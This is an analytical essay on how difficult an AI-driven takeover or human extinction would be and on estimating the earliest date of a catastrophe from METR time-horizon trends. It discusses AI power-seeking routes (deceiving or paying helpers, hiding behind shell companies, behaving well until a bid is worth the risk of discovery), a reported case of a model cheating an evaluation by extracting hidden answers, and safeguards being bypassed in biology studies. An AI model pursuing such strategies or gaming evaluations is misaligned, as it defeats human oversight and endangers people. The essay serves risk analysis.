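# How Hard It Would Be to Destroy the World with AI, and What That Means for When a Catastrophe Could Happen

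## What it means to destroy the world, and what makes it difficult

Researchers have argued for years over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy the world, either by killing everyone or by permanently taking control of the future away from people. The argument reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Coxon's post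 had drawn over 110 million views by the next day.

Many of those readers wanted to know how software would do such a thing. "How could that happen?" is the first of the public's questions in Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, went through five scenarios in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* and offered some reassurance about four of them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments "sci-fi" in Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected instead that Coxon gave no evidence of wrongdoing and no remedy. Coxon himself conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

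Neither Coxon nor Hubinger thinks present systems could destroy the world. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction now because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the degree required. In the reply NDTV printed, Hubinger worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) arising from systems that improve themselves. The dispute is therefore about machines that do not exist yet, and much of it is about how capable they would have to be.

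### Whether an AI could, and whether it would

How hard it would be for an AI to destroy the world is a separate question from whether it would want to harm anybody. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) separates the two in a six-premise argument for catastrophe. The fourth premise is that some AI systems, because of problems with their objectives, will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. One can accept the fourth and reject the fifth, since an AI may try and fail. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, and that people will still contain them.

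The risk is then the probability of an attempt times the probability that the attempt succeeds, so confidence that AI systems will turn out hostile does not by itself mean the risk is high. To use invented numbers, someone who thinks an attempt is 90% likely but gives it a 1% chance of success should put the risk at 0.9%. Someone who thinks an attempt is only 10% likely but gives it a 90% chance of success should put the risk at 9%, ten times higher.

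The two factors affect each other, because difficulty also deters attempts. An AI that understands its situation well is less likely to make a bid for power that will probably fail. Carlsmith points out that such a system might behave well long after its release because an open bid is not yet worth the risk of discovery. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, since an AI that could not win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

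### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

"Doom", the word most people used in September, covers several outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two people who put the chance of doom at 10% may be estimating different things.

Extinction means that every human dies. A well-known fictional example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI releases a biological weapon that wipes people out.

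In a takeover, AI systems, or a small group using them, gain control of the world that everyone else together cannot reverse. *AI 2027* also describes a takeover, because its AI systems marginalize people before exterminating them. If the story had ended before the extermination, it would still have been a takeover, with everybody alive.

Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its future. This need not involve an attack, or even a moment at which anyone seizes anything. The case in Hindustan Times is a future like that of the film *WALL-E*, in which people hand over one decision after another to machines until they can no longer shape their own destiny, or even understand it. (Carlsmith uses the word more widely, so that killing everyone counts as one way of disempowering them.)

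Causing human extinction is harder than controlling a population. To cause extinction, an actor has to reach every last survivor, however remote or hidden. To control a population, it only has to hold the government, the armed forces, the money and the means of communication. Occupying powers have ruled peoples many times their own number without being able to kill them all. Walsh, in his CNA commentary, guesses that the world's remaining nuclear stockpiles might be enough to kill half of humanity, mostly through famine. That would leave some four billion people alive, far short of extinction, but the threat of it might be more than enough to gain control. Carlsmith makes the related point that threats of destruction could help an AI achieve quite different goals, and that its main route to power might be largely peaceful, through selling goods and services that people want.

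Extinction, though, differs from takeover in more than difficulty. A lone attacker with a pathogen might kill a great many people without ever governing anyone. After a takeover, killing everyone becomes easier, because nobody can interfere and the victor need not hurry. But doing so could endanger the victor if it still needed people to keep the power stations running.

### Who might attempt it

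Most of the September warnings were about what a misaligned AI might do, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Carlsmith uses the word only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives, so a self-driving car that hits a wall because of a dirty camera is not misaligned. He explains why this matters by comparison with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to avoid the cleaners, as a capable AI with the wrong objectives might.

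People using an obedient AI could also attempt it. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* defines misuse as cases caused mainly by human decisions, and excludes those where an AI clearly works against its operators. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist prominent in AI safety, told AFP in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two. Human attackers have hands, passports and bank accounts, which an AI lacks, and a head of government may also have an army. But they need a model that will help them. Anthropic says it blocked a request for help with research on making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful.

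In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about a single AI coming to dominate the world, but Carlsmith argues that the danger could also come from many AIs acting together. Chimpanzees are powerless against humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. Copies of one system may share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. Systems with different goals might join forces against people or get in each other's way, and it is hard to predict which, so many misaligned AIs are not automatically worse than one.

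### Skill, resources, opposition and time

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that affect whether a bid for power succeeds, including hacking, secrecy, human labour and weapons. They fit fairly well into four groups, although Carlsmith does not group them this way.

Carlsmith argues that an AI need not be superintelligent to be worth worrying about, although most discussions start with skill and usually assume that it must be. It only has to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy, even if it is mediocre at everything else. He admits that this bar is somewhat low, since a system might clear it and still threaten nobody. An AI that beats the best individual at a task might also still lose to the best organisation using the best tools, including other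 AI. He has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that there is one.

A sufficiently clever AI might find a method that nobody has thought of. Russell says that chimpanzees, asked how humans could wipe them out, probably could not give all the right answers. Walsh calls this sort of argument an annoying catch-22, and he has a point, because failing to find a workable plan could never count against it. Carlsmith thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is suggestive but far from conclusive. He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A gap in intelligence therefore does not guarantee control. We should be equally slow to rule out unknown methods and to assume that an AI could do anything physically possible.

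An AI would need resources to carry out a plan to destroy the world. Walsh objects that the famous thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI turns the planet into paper clips "confuses intelligence with power". An AI needs computers to run on, and more of them to run many copies of itself or train a successor. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars. The AI also needs money, which it might get by earning, investing or stealing it. It needs machines that act in the physical world, and automated factories, laboratories and drones would be far more useful to it than equipment that requires a human operator. Without such machines, it would need human helpers, whom it could pay, persuade, deceive or blackmail.

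Opposition is anything that resists the AI. For Walsh, this includes planning permission, lawsuits and protesters blocking bulldozers. Those obstacles apply to an AI that works openly and asks permission, but a hostile one would have good reason to hide behind a shell company or impersonate a human customer. It is less clear how much it could do while hidden, because large-scale research and manufacturing need buildings, workers and electricity, which people notice. The opposition also includes police forces, security teams and armies, the AI systems that work for them, and perhaps other misaligned AIs with plans of their own.

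Finally, destroying the world would take time. Some kinds of science need physical experiments that can only be sped up so much, and factories take a while to build. The longer the preparations take, the more time defenders have to discover them.

An actor that lacks one of these can sometimes make up for it with another. An AI that is very good at hacking may not need money, because it can steal computing power it would otherwise have to rent. It may not need force if it spends years making itself useful and gaining influence. Secrecy weakens the opposition and so gives the AI more time. How intelligent the AI would have to be therefore depends on what else it has. A system that already ran a country's weapons and power grid would need much less skill than one confined to a guarded data centre.

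### A moving target

The difficulty of destroying the world therefore changes over time, so an estimate of it should specify a date. Carlsmith notes that an AI skilled at hacking in absolute terms would still have to get past the defences of its own time. He expects the world that faces powerful AI to be considerably better than the world of 2021 at detecting and restraining it, partly with the help of AI. But automation could make the task easier, because an AI could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons without human hands. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that conclusion depends on armed forces keeping AI out of nuclear decision-making.

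The deciding factor is the gap in technology or power between the actor and everyone who might resist. Bostrom calls a gap large enough to allow complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. A company or government might have this advantage and choose not to use it. The advantage doesn't require any particular level of technology, since a machine that would be decisive against a world without AI could be quite ordinary in a world full of rivals.

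The faster AI progresses, the shorter the lead a developer needs. If, for example, the capability of the best AI systems doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival has systems about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. This is why Carlsmith warns that rapid progress could turn a small lead in calendar time into a large absolute advantage.

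But people could lose control even if no one ever held such a lead. Carlsmith describes a world where nearly all of the most capable AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. He would call the human position in that world "tenuous" even if the systems were evenly matched and at odds with one another.

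## How the difficulty of takeover sets the earliest date of a catastrophe

If Coxon is right that present systems are not yet intelligent enough, then AI has to improve before anyone could destroy the world with it. Improvement takes time, and a harder task should take more of it. No founding paper sets out this argument in full, but most of its parts are familiar from Carlsmith and from people who forecast AI progress. It runs as follows:

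1. An AI, or people using one, can take over the world or kill everyone only by some route, and each route demands a certain capability and certain resources against the defences of the day. The least that would probably be enough is the *takeover threshold*.
2. No AI system has reached the threshold yet.
3. AI capability grows at a limited speed, so reaching the threshold will take time.
4. An actor that has everything it needs must still carry out the plan. The time this takes is the *execution time*.
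5. A route therefore cannot end in catastrophe until AI has reached the threshold for that route and the execution time has passed.
6. An attacker needs only one route, so the earliest date of a catastrophe is the date of whichever route can finish first.

If this is right, people have at least until that date to work on alignment, defence and law, or somewhat less if the point of no return comes before the catastrophe.

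The public can't be sure that no system has reached the threshold, because companies keep their best models to themselves for months. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October 2026 for models that it had still not released in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An AI below the threshold might also attempt a takeover and succeed by luck, since the threshold is the point at which a takeover would *probably* succeed.

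### A simple model

A formula makes the argument easier to examine. It is only an illustration and comes from no published forecast. For route *i*:

**earliest date = now + T × log₂(Dᵢ / C) + eᵢ**

Here C is the capability of the best AI systems today, Dᵢ is the capability the route needs, T is the time AI capability takes to double, and eᵢ is the execution time. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If a route needs eight times today's capability, AI must double three times (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). With a doubling time of six months, that takes a year and a half. If the plan then takes two years to carry out, the earliest date is three and a half years away. The earliest date for the world as a whole is the earliest date among all the routes.

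If AI has already passed the threshold for a route, the middle term is zero and only the execution time remains. The gradual handover of decisions to machines may be close to this case, because it might need little more capability than AI already has. It could still take decades to carry out.

An actor's resources affect the formula through Dᵢ. The same plan requires a less capable AI if a government with an army carries it out than if an escaped AI with no money does, so it counts as a different route for each.

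### Measuring capability in hours

To use the formula, we need a scale for C. The best-known candidate is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

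The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

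*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). His colleague Eli Lifland lowered his from five and a half months to four and a half. Four months is a reasonable fast case and seven months a reasonable slow case.

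On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. It also had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and estimated the rest. The uncertainty was already large for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

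In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

METR published a revised measurement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and some abilities are still growing exponentially. The example below still uses the 16-hour figure from May 2026 and counts from that month.

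### Two invented routes

Suppose there are only two ways to destroy the world. The slow route needs an AI with a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one expert's work, followed by five years of building. The hard route needs a horizon of 2,000,000 hours, about a thousand years of one expert's work, but then takes only six months. Both routes are made up, and nobody knows the figures for any real one.

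| | Slow route | Hard route |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | 2,000 hours | 2,000,000 hours |
| Doublings needed from 16 hours | 7.0 | 16.9 |
| Time to threshold, doubling every 4 months | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| Time to threshold, doubling every 7 months | 4.1 years | 9.9 years |
| Execution time | 5 years | 6 months |
| **Earliest date, doubling every 4 months** | **7.3 years** | **6.1 years** |
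| **Earliest date, doubling every 7 months** | **9.1 years** | **10.4 years** |

If capability doubles every four months, which is Kokotajlo's revised estimate, the hard route comes first, in 2032, more than a year ahead of the slow route. If it doubles every seven months, the slow route comes first, in 2035. The order changes at a doubling time of about 5.4 months. At the five and a half months that Kokotajlo and Lifland used before April, the two routes would finish within a month of each other. A modest change in the estimated speed of progress can therefore change which danger deserves attention first.

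### What moves the date

In this model, errors about difficulty have little effect on the date, so two people could disagree widely about how capable an AI must be to take over the world and still roughly agree about when it could. A route that is ten times harder than someone thought needs 3.3 more doublings, which delays it by 13 months in the fast case and 23 months in the slow case. The hard route needs a thousand times the capability of the slow route, yet AI reaches its threshold only 3.3 years later in the fast case and 5.8 years later in the slow case.

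Kokotajlo's forecast has a real example of this. He estimates when AI will be so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April he cut the horizon he thought this would require (at 80% success) from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change is worth about six months. His median date moved much further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he also revised the speed of progress and took in data on new models. (His own model is more complicated than this formula, so the division is rough.)

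The doubling time has a larger effect, and the effect grows with the difficulty of the route. Each month added to the doubling time delays the slow route by seven months and the hard route by seventeen.

Execution time delays the earliest date of a catastrophe by its full length. To gain five years by making a task harder for an AI to work out, defenders would have to make it about 380 times harder in the slow case and more than 30,000 times harder in the fast case. A physical step that takes five years adds the same delay. The argument therefore depends heavily on how long an AI would need to build enough robots.

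This formula may give too late a date, because it adds the full execution time after AI reaches the threshold, when part of the work may already be complete. For example, if companies have already built automated factories for commercial reasons, an attacker does not have to wait for them. A very capable AI might also find a faster method than the one people assumed when estimating the delay.

### Why one open route is enough

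If Walsh is completely right about the four scenarios on which he offered reassurance in CNA, the earliest date for a catastrophe is the date of the fifth scenario, or of a sixth that he did not consider. Proof that one route would take fifty years puts no limit on how soon the others could succeed.

Evidence that a route to takeover is feasible carries more weight than evidence that one is hard. If somebody showed that an AI could take over by one method within eight years, the earliest date would be at most eight years away, however hard the other methods were. To show that a catastrophe couldn't happen before a given date, somebody would have to rule out every route, including any that nobody has thought of.

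Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because at least one route can be likely to be open by a given date even when each route alone is unlikely to be. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 10% chance of being open by 2032. If the chances were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was open. The true figure would be lower, because faster progress in AI would open all the routes sooner, but it would still be higher than the chance for the most likely route alone.

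We can rule out an early catastrophe if we find something that every route to it requires and that nobody can obtain quickly. For example, an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need a way to keep its computers running without people. If obtaining that would take ten years, no plan in which such an AI kills everyone could succeed sooner, including plans nobody has thought of. This limit would not apply to a human terrorist, who might not care what happens afterwards.

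### Whether hours of software work measure the right thing

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are tidier than most real work, and a computer can score the results. The human testers start each task without context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than to people who already know the project. METR has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

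The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on real research, far below the table's starting point of 16 hours. If the right starting point is two and a half hours, every threshold in the table is reached 11 months later in the fast case and 19 months later in the slow one.

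In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares horizons based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. If, for illustration, they overstated it by a factor of 32, AI would reach every threshold 20 months later in the fast case and almost three years later in the slow one. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the doubling time would be longer too, which would be a stronger objection than a fixed overstatement.

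It is too early to be sure of that. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at the March success rate had therefore more than doubled in about seven months, which fits the slow case or something faster. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved.

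A takeover would also need abilities that METR's main chart did not cover. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different levels of ability, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several factors of ten. Strategy may be one of the weaker areas. Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plan to take over the world would need a good deal of this kind of judgement, and it would face opponents who react.

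The 50% success rate is also too low for such a plan. If a plan has ten steps and the AI has an even chance at each, the whole plan works about once in a thousand attempts, and the first failure may alert everybody. An attacker would want much higher reliability, and at any given date the AI's horizon is shorter when the required reliability is higher.

Dividing the work among copies of an AI would bring the date forward. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Very few projects consist of a thousand years of work that one mind must do in sequence. If an AI could divide the hard route into a thousand parts of a year each and run a copy of itself on every part, it might need a horizon of only 2,000 hours. That is ten fewer doublings, which would bring its threshold 3.3 years closer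 in the fast case. The AI would still have to find enough computing power for the copies and coordinate them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different scale, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it, although nearly three years separate them. Over the same period, METR's horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that improvement, which came from later stages of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Nobody has worked out what METR horizon a takeover would require, either.

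### Jumps and self-accelerating research

The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but capability sometimes jumps. In January 2026, when the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and came only two and a half months after its predecessor. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

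A single leap of that size equals about 1.3 doublings, so it brings every date forward by five to nine months. Progress could then continue at the old rate. A lasting increase in the rate of progress is much more serious, because it shortens every later doubling.

The best evidence of a lasting increase comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better successor.) METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The Indian Express reports that an index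 of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, because their scores raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump.

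Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain overall unless they were exaggerating or something else was holding the research back. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Progress on its own version of a similar index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024.

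If a twofold speed-up lasted, and if time horizons kept pace with the index, a doubling time of four months would fall to two. The hard route would then reach its threshold in 2.8 years rather than 5.6. Under recursive self-improvement, the doubling time would keep shrinking. If the next doubling took four months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, the slow route would reach its threshold in 1.7 years and the hard route in 2.8, so a thousandfold difference in difficulty would add only about a year. In theory, any number of doublings would take less than 40 months. Progress would eventually hit some physical limit, but until then even very difficult routes would become feasible soon after easy ones.

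Execution times would not automatically shrink in the same way. If the slow route still takes five years to execute and the hard route six months, the slow route finishes in 6.7 years and the hard route in 3.3. The faster AI improves, the more the earliest date depends on how quickly an attacker can act in the physical world. The threshold Dᵢ would also change during those years as defenders improved their tools or handed more of their systems to AI, so the relevant value is the one on the day of the attempt.

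### Why the earliest date is not a forecast

An AI that could take over the world might not try to, or its developer might deny it the opportunity. The probability of a catastrophe on the earliest possible date could therefore be close to zero. A forecast would also have to account for the chance that somebody tries and the chance that nobody stops them.

Forecasters also give dates for different events, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Some predict when a certain kind of AI will arrive, while others predict its first large physical effects, a visible takeover or the death of everyone. After METR's report, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues predicted that an AI able to do all AI research better than people would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That date is for a capability, and under the formula a takeover would come only after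 any further doublings and execution time it required.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, came closer to dating the catastrophe itself. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself thinks a loss of control in 2027 is realistic but unlikely. Running the formula backwards shows what a takeover as soon as Christiano warned of would require. At four months per doubling, AI would become only about three to eight times as capable in that period, so the threshold would have to be very near and the execution time almost nothing. At two months per doubling, AI could become 8 to 64 times as capable. Christiano does expect very rapid progress. But to share his warning, someone who thinks a takeover needs a thousand times the capability of present systems would have to expect ten doublings within a year,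 or about one every five weeks.

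## Killing everyone directly: nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate

An AI could in theory kill everyone without first taking control of anything, if it had a weapon that reached all eight billion people. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, and they could not settle the question for pathogens. They thought heating the climate could cause extinction, although it was unclear what AI would add.

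The RAND team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. He doubted that forecasts of the chance of extinction were much use to policymakers, so the team looked for obstacles instead. They chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls this a wargame,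 but RAND describes it as scenario-based analysis.

The hypothesis covers every possible route, but the team examined only three. "Conclusively" is also a high standard, because a scenario that might well work does not meet it.

### The last few thousand people

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

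Walsh guessed that the world's nuclear weapons might kill half of humanity. It would take about 21 such halvings to reduce eight billion people to 5,000, and 33 to leave one person. Each halving is likely to be harder than the one before, because the survivors are the people hardest to reach with the weapon, such as islanders, crews at sea and families who have shut themselves away.

A population large enough to recover might still die out later. RAND's researchers point out that the survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. But that catastrophe might not come for centuries, which would give the survivors time to recover.

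### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched every one. If an attacker spread the warheads evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have to destroy about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica, which is far more than any warhead can.

In a nuclear war, famine would probably kill more people than the explosions. Soot from burning cities would fill the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. RAND's researchers concluded that even the worst fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. The meteor comparison is only partly reassuring, because most of the land animals that survived were small. But people can store food, catch fish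 and move to where crops still grow.

The researchers considered three ways in which AI might start such a war. A government could give AI a role in the decision to launch. An AI could deceive the people who make that decision, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. It might gain control of the weapons through computer networks if safeguards were weak. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, notes that the researchers treated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

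They concluded that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This does not rule out a war that kills billions. The conclusion also depends on the size of the arsenals, which an AI or a government with enough factories could increase.

### Pathogens

A pathogen copies itself and its victims spread it, so an attacker would not need a separate weapon for every town. Natural plagues have never come close to killing everyone, but Vermeer's team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world.

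The main obstacle is that people would respond. Anyone who heard of a disease that killed nearly all its victims would try to avoid other people, and some communities are already isolated. Even a pathogen that killed everyone it infected would leave 800,000 survivors if one person in 10,000 never caught it.

The attacker would then have to find the survivors and kill them in some other way. An AI might be unable to do this, because the people who ran its power stations and data centres would by then be dead or in hiding, and it would have to operate without them.

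An attacker might also combine methods. RAND's researchers suggest that a pathogen would not have to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining centres of population. If two methods each spared one person in a thousand, and the chances of surviving them were independent, both together would spare one in a million, or about 8,000 people. More would survive if the same people tended to escape both methods, as those in a village on a remote island are likely to.

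The researchers could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Vermeer puts it somewhat more strongly in Scientific American, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

### Who would do the laboratory work

The computer scientist Eric Xing has objected that an AI would still have to get the laboratory work done. The usual answer is that human helpers could do it, whether or not they knew what it was for. RAND's researchers likewise concluded that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots.

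The strength of that answer depends on who could help. If the work takes years of training, few people can do it, and those few are likely to realise what they are making. But if an AI can guide a beginner through it, an enormous number of people could help or might attempt attacks of their own.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI can guide beginners. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus that participants produced was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,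 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They taught participants only safety and, before the trial began, how to use AI, so participants had to work out the procedures themselves.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far.

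After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. Small gains could add up over a long project, but the estimate for completing all three core tasks was no higher, at 1.3 times.

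Too few people finished for the trial to settle whether AI helps. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two-thirds of the time. It is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

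AI gave the participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but it often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

AI helps beginners much more when all the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models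 despite their safeguards.

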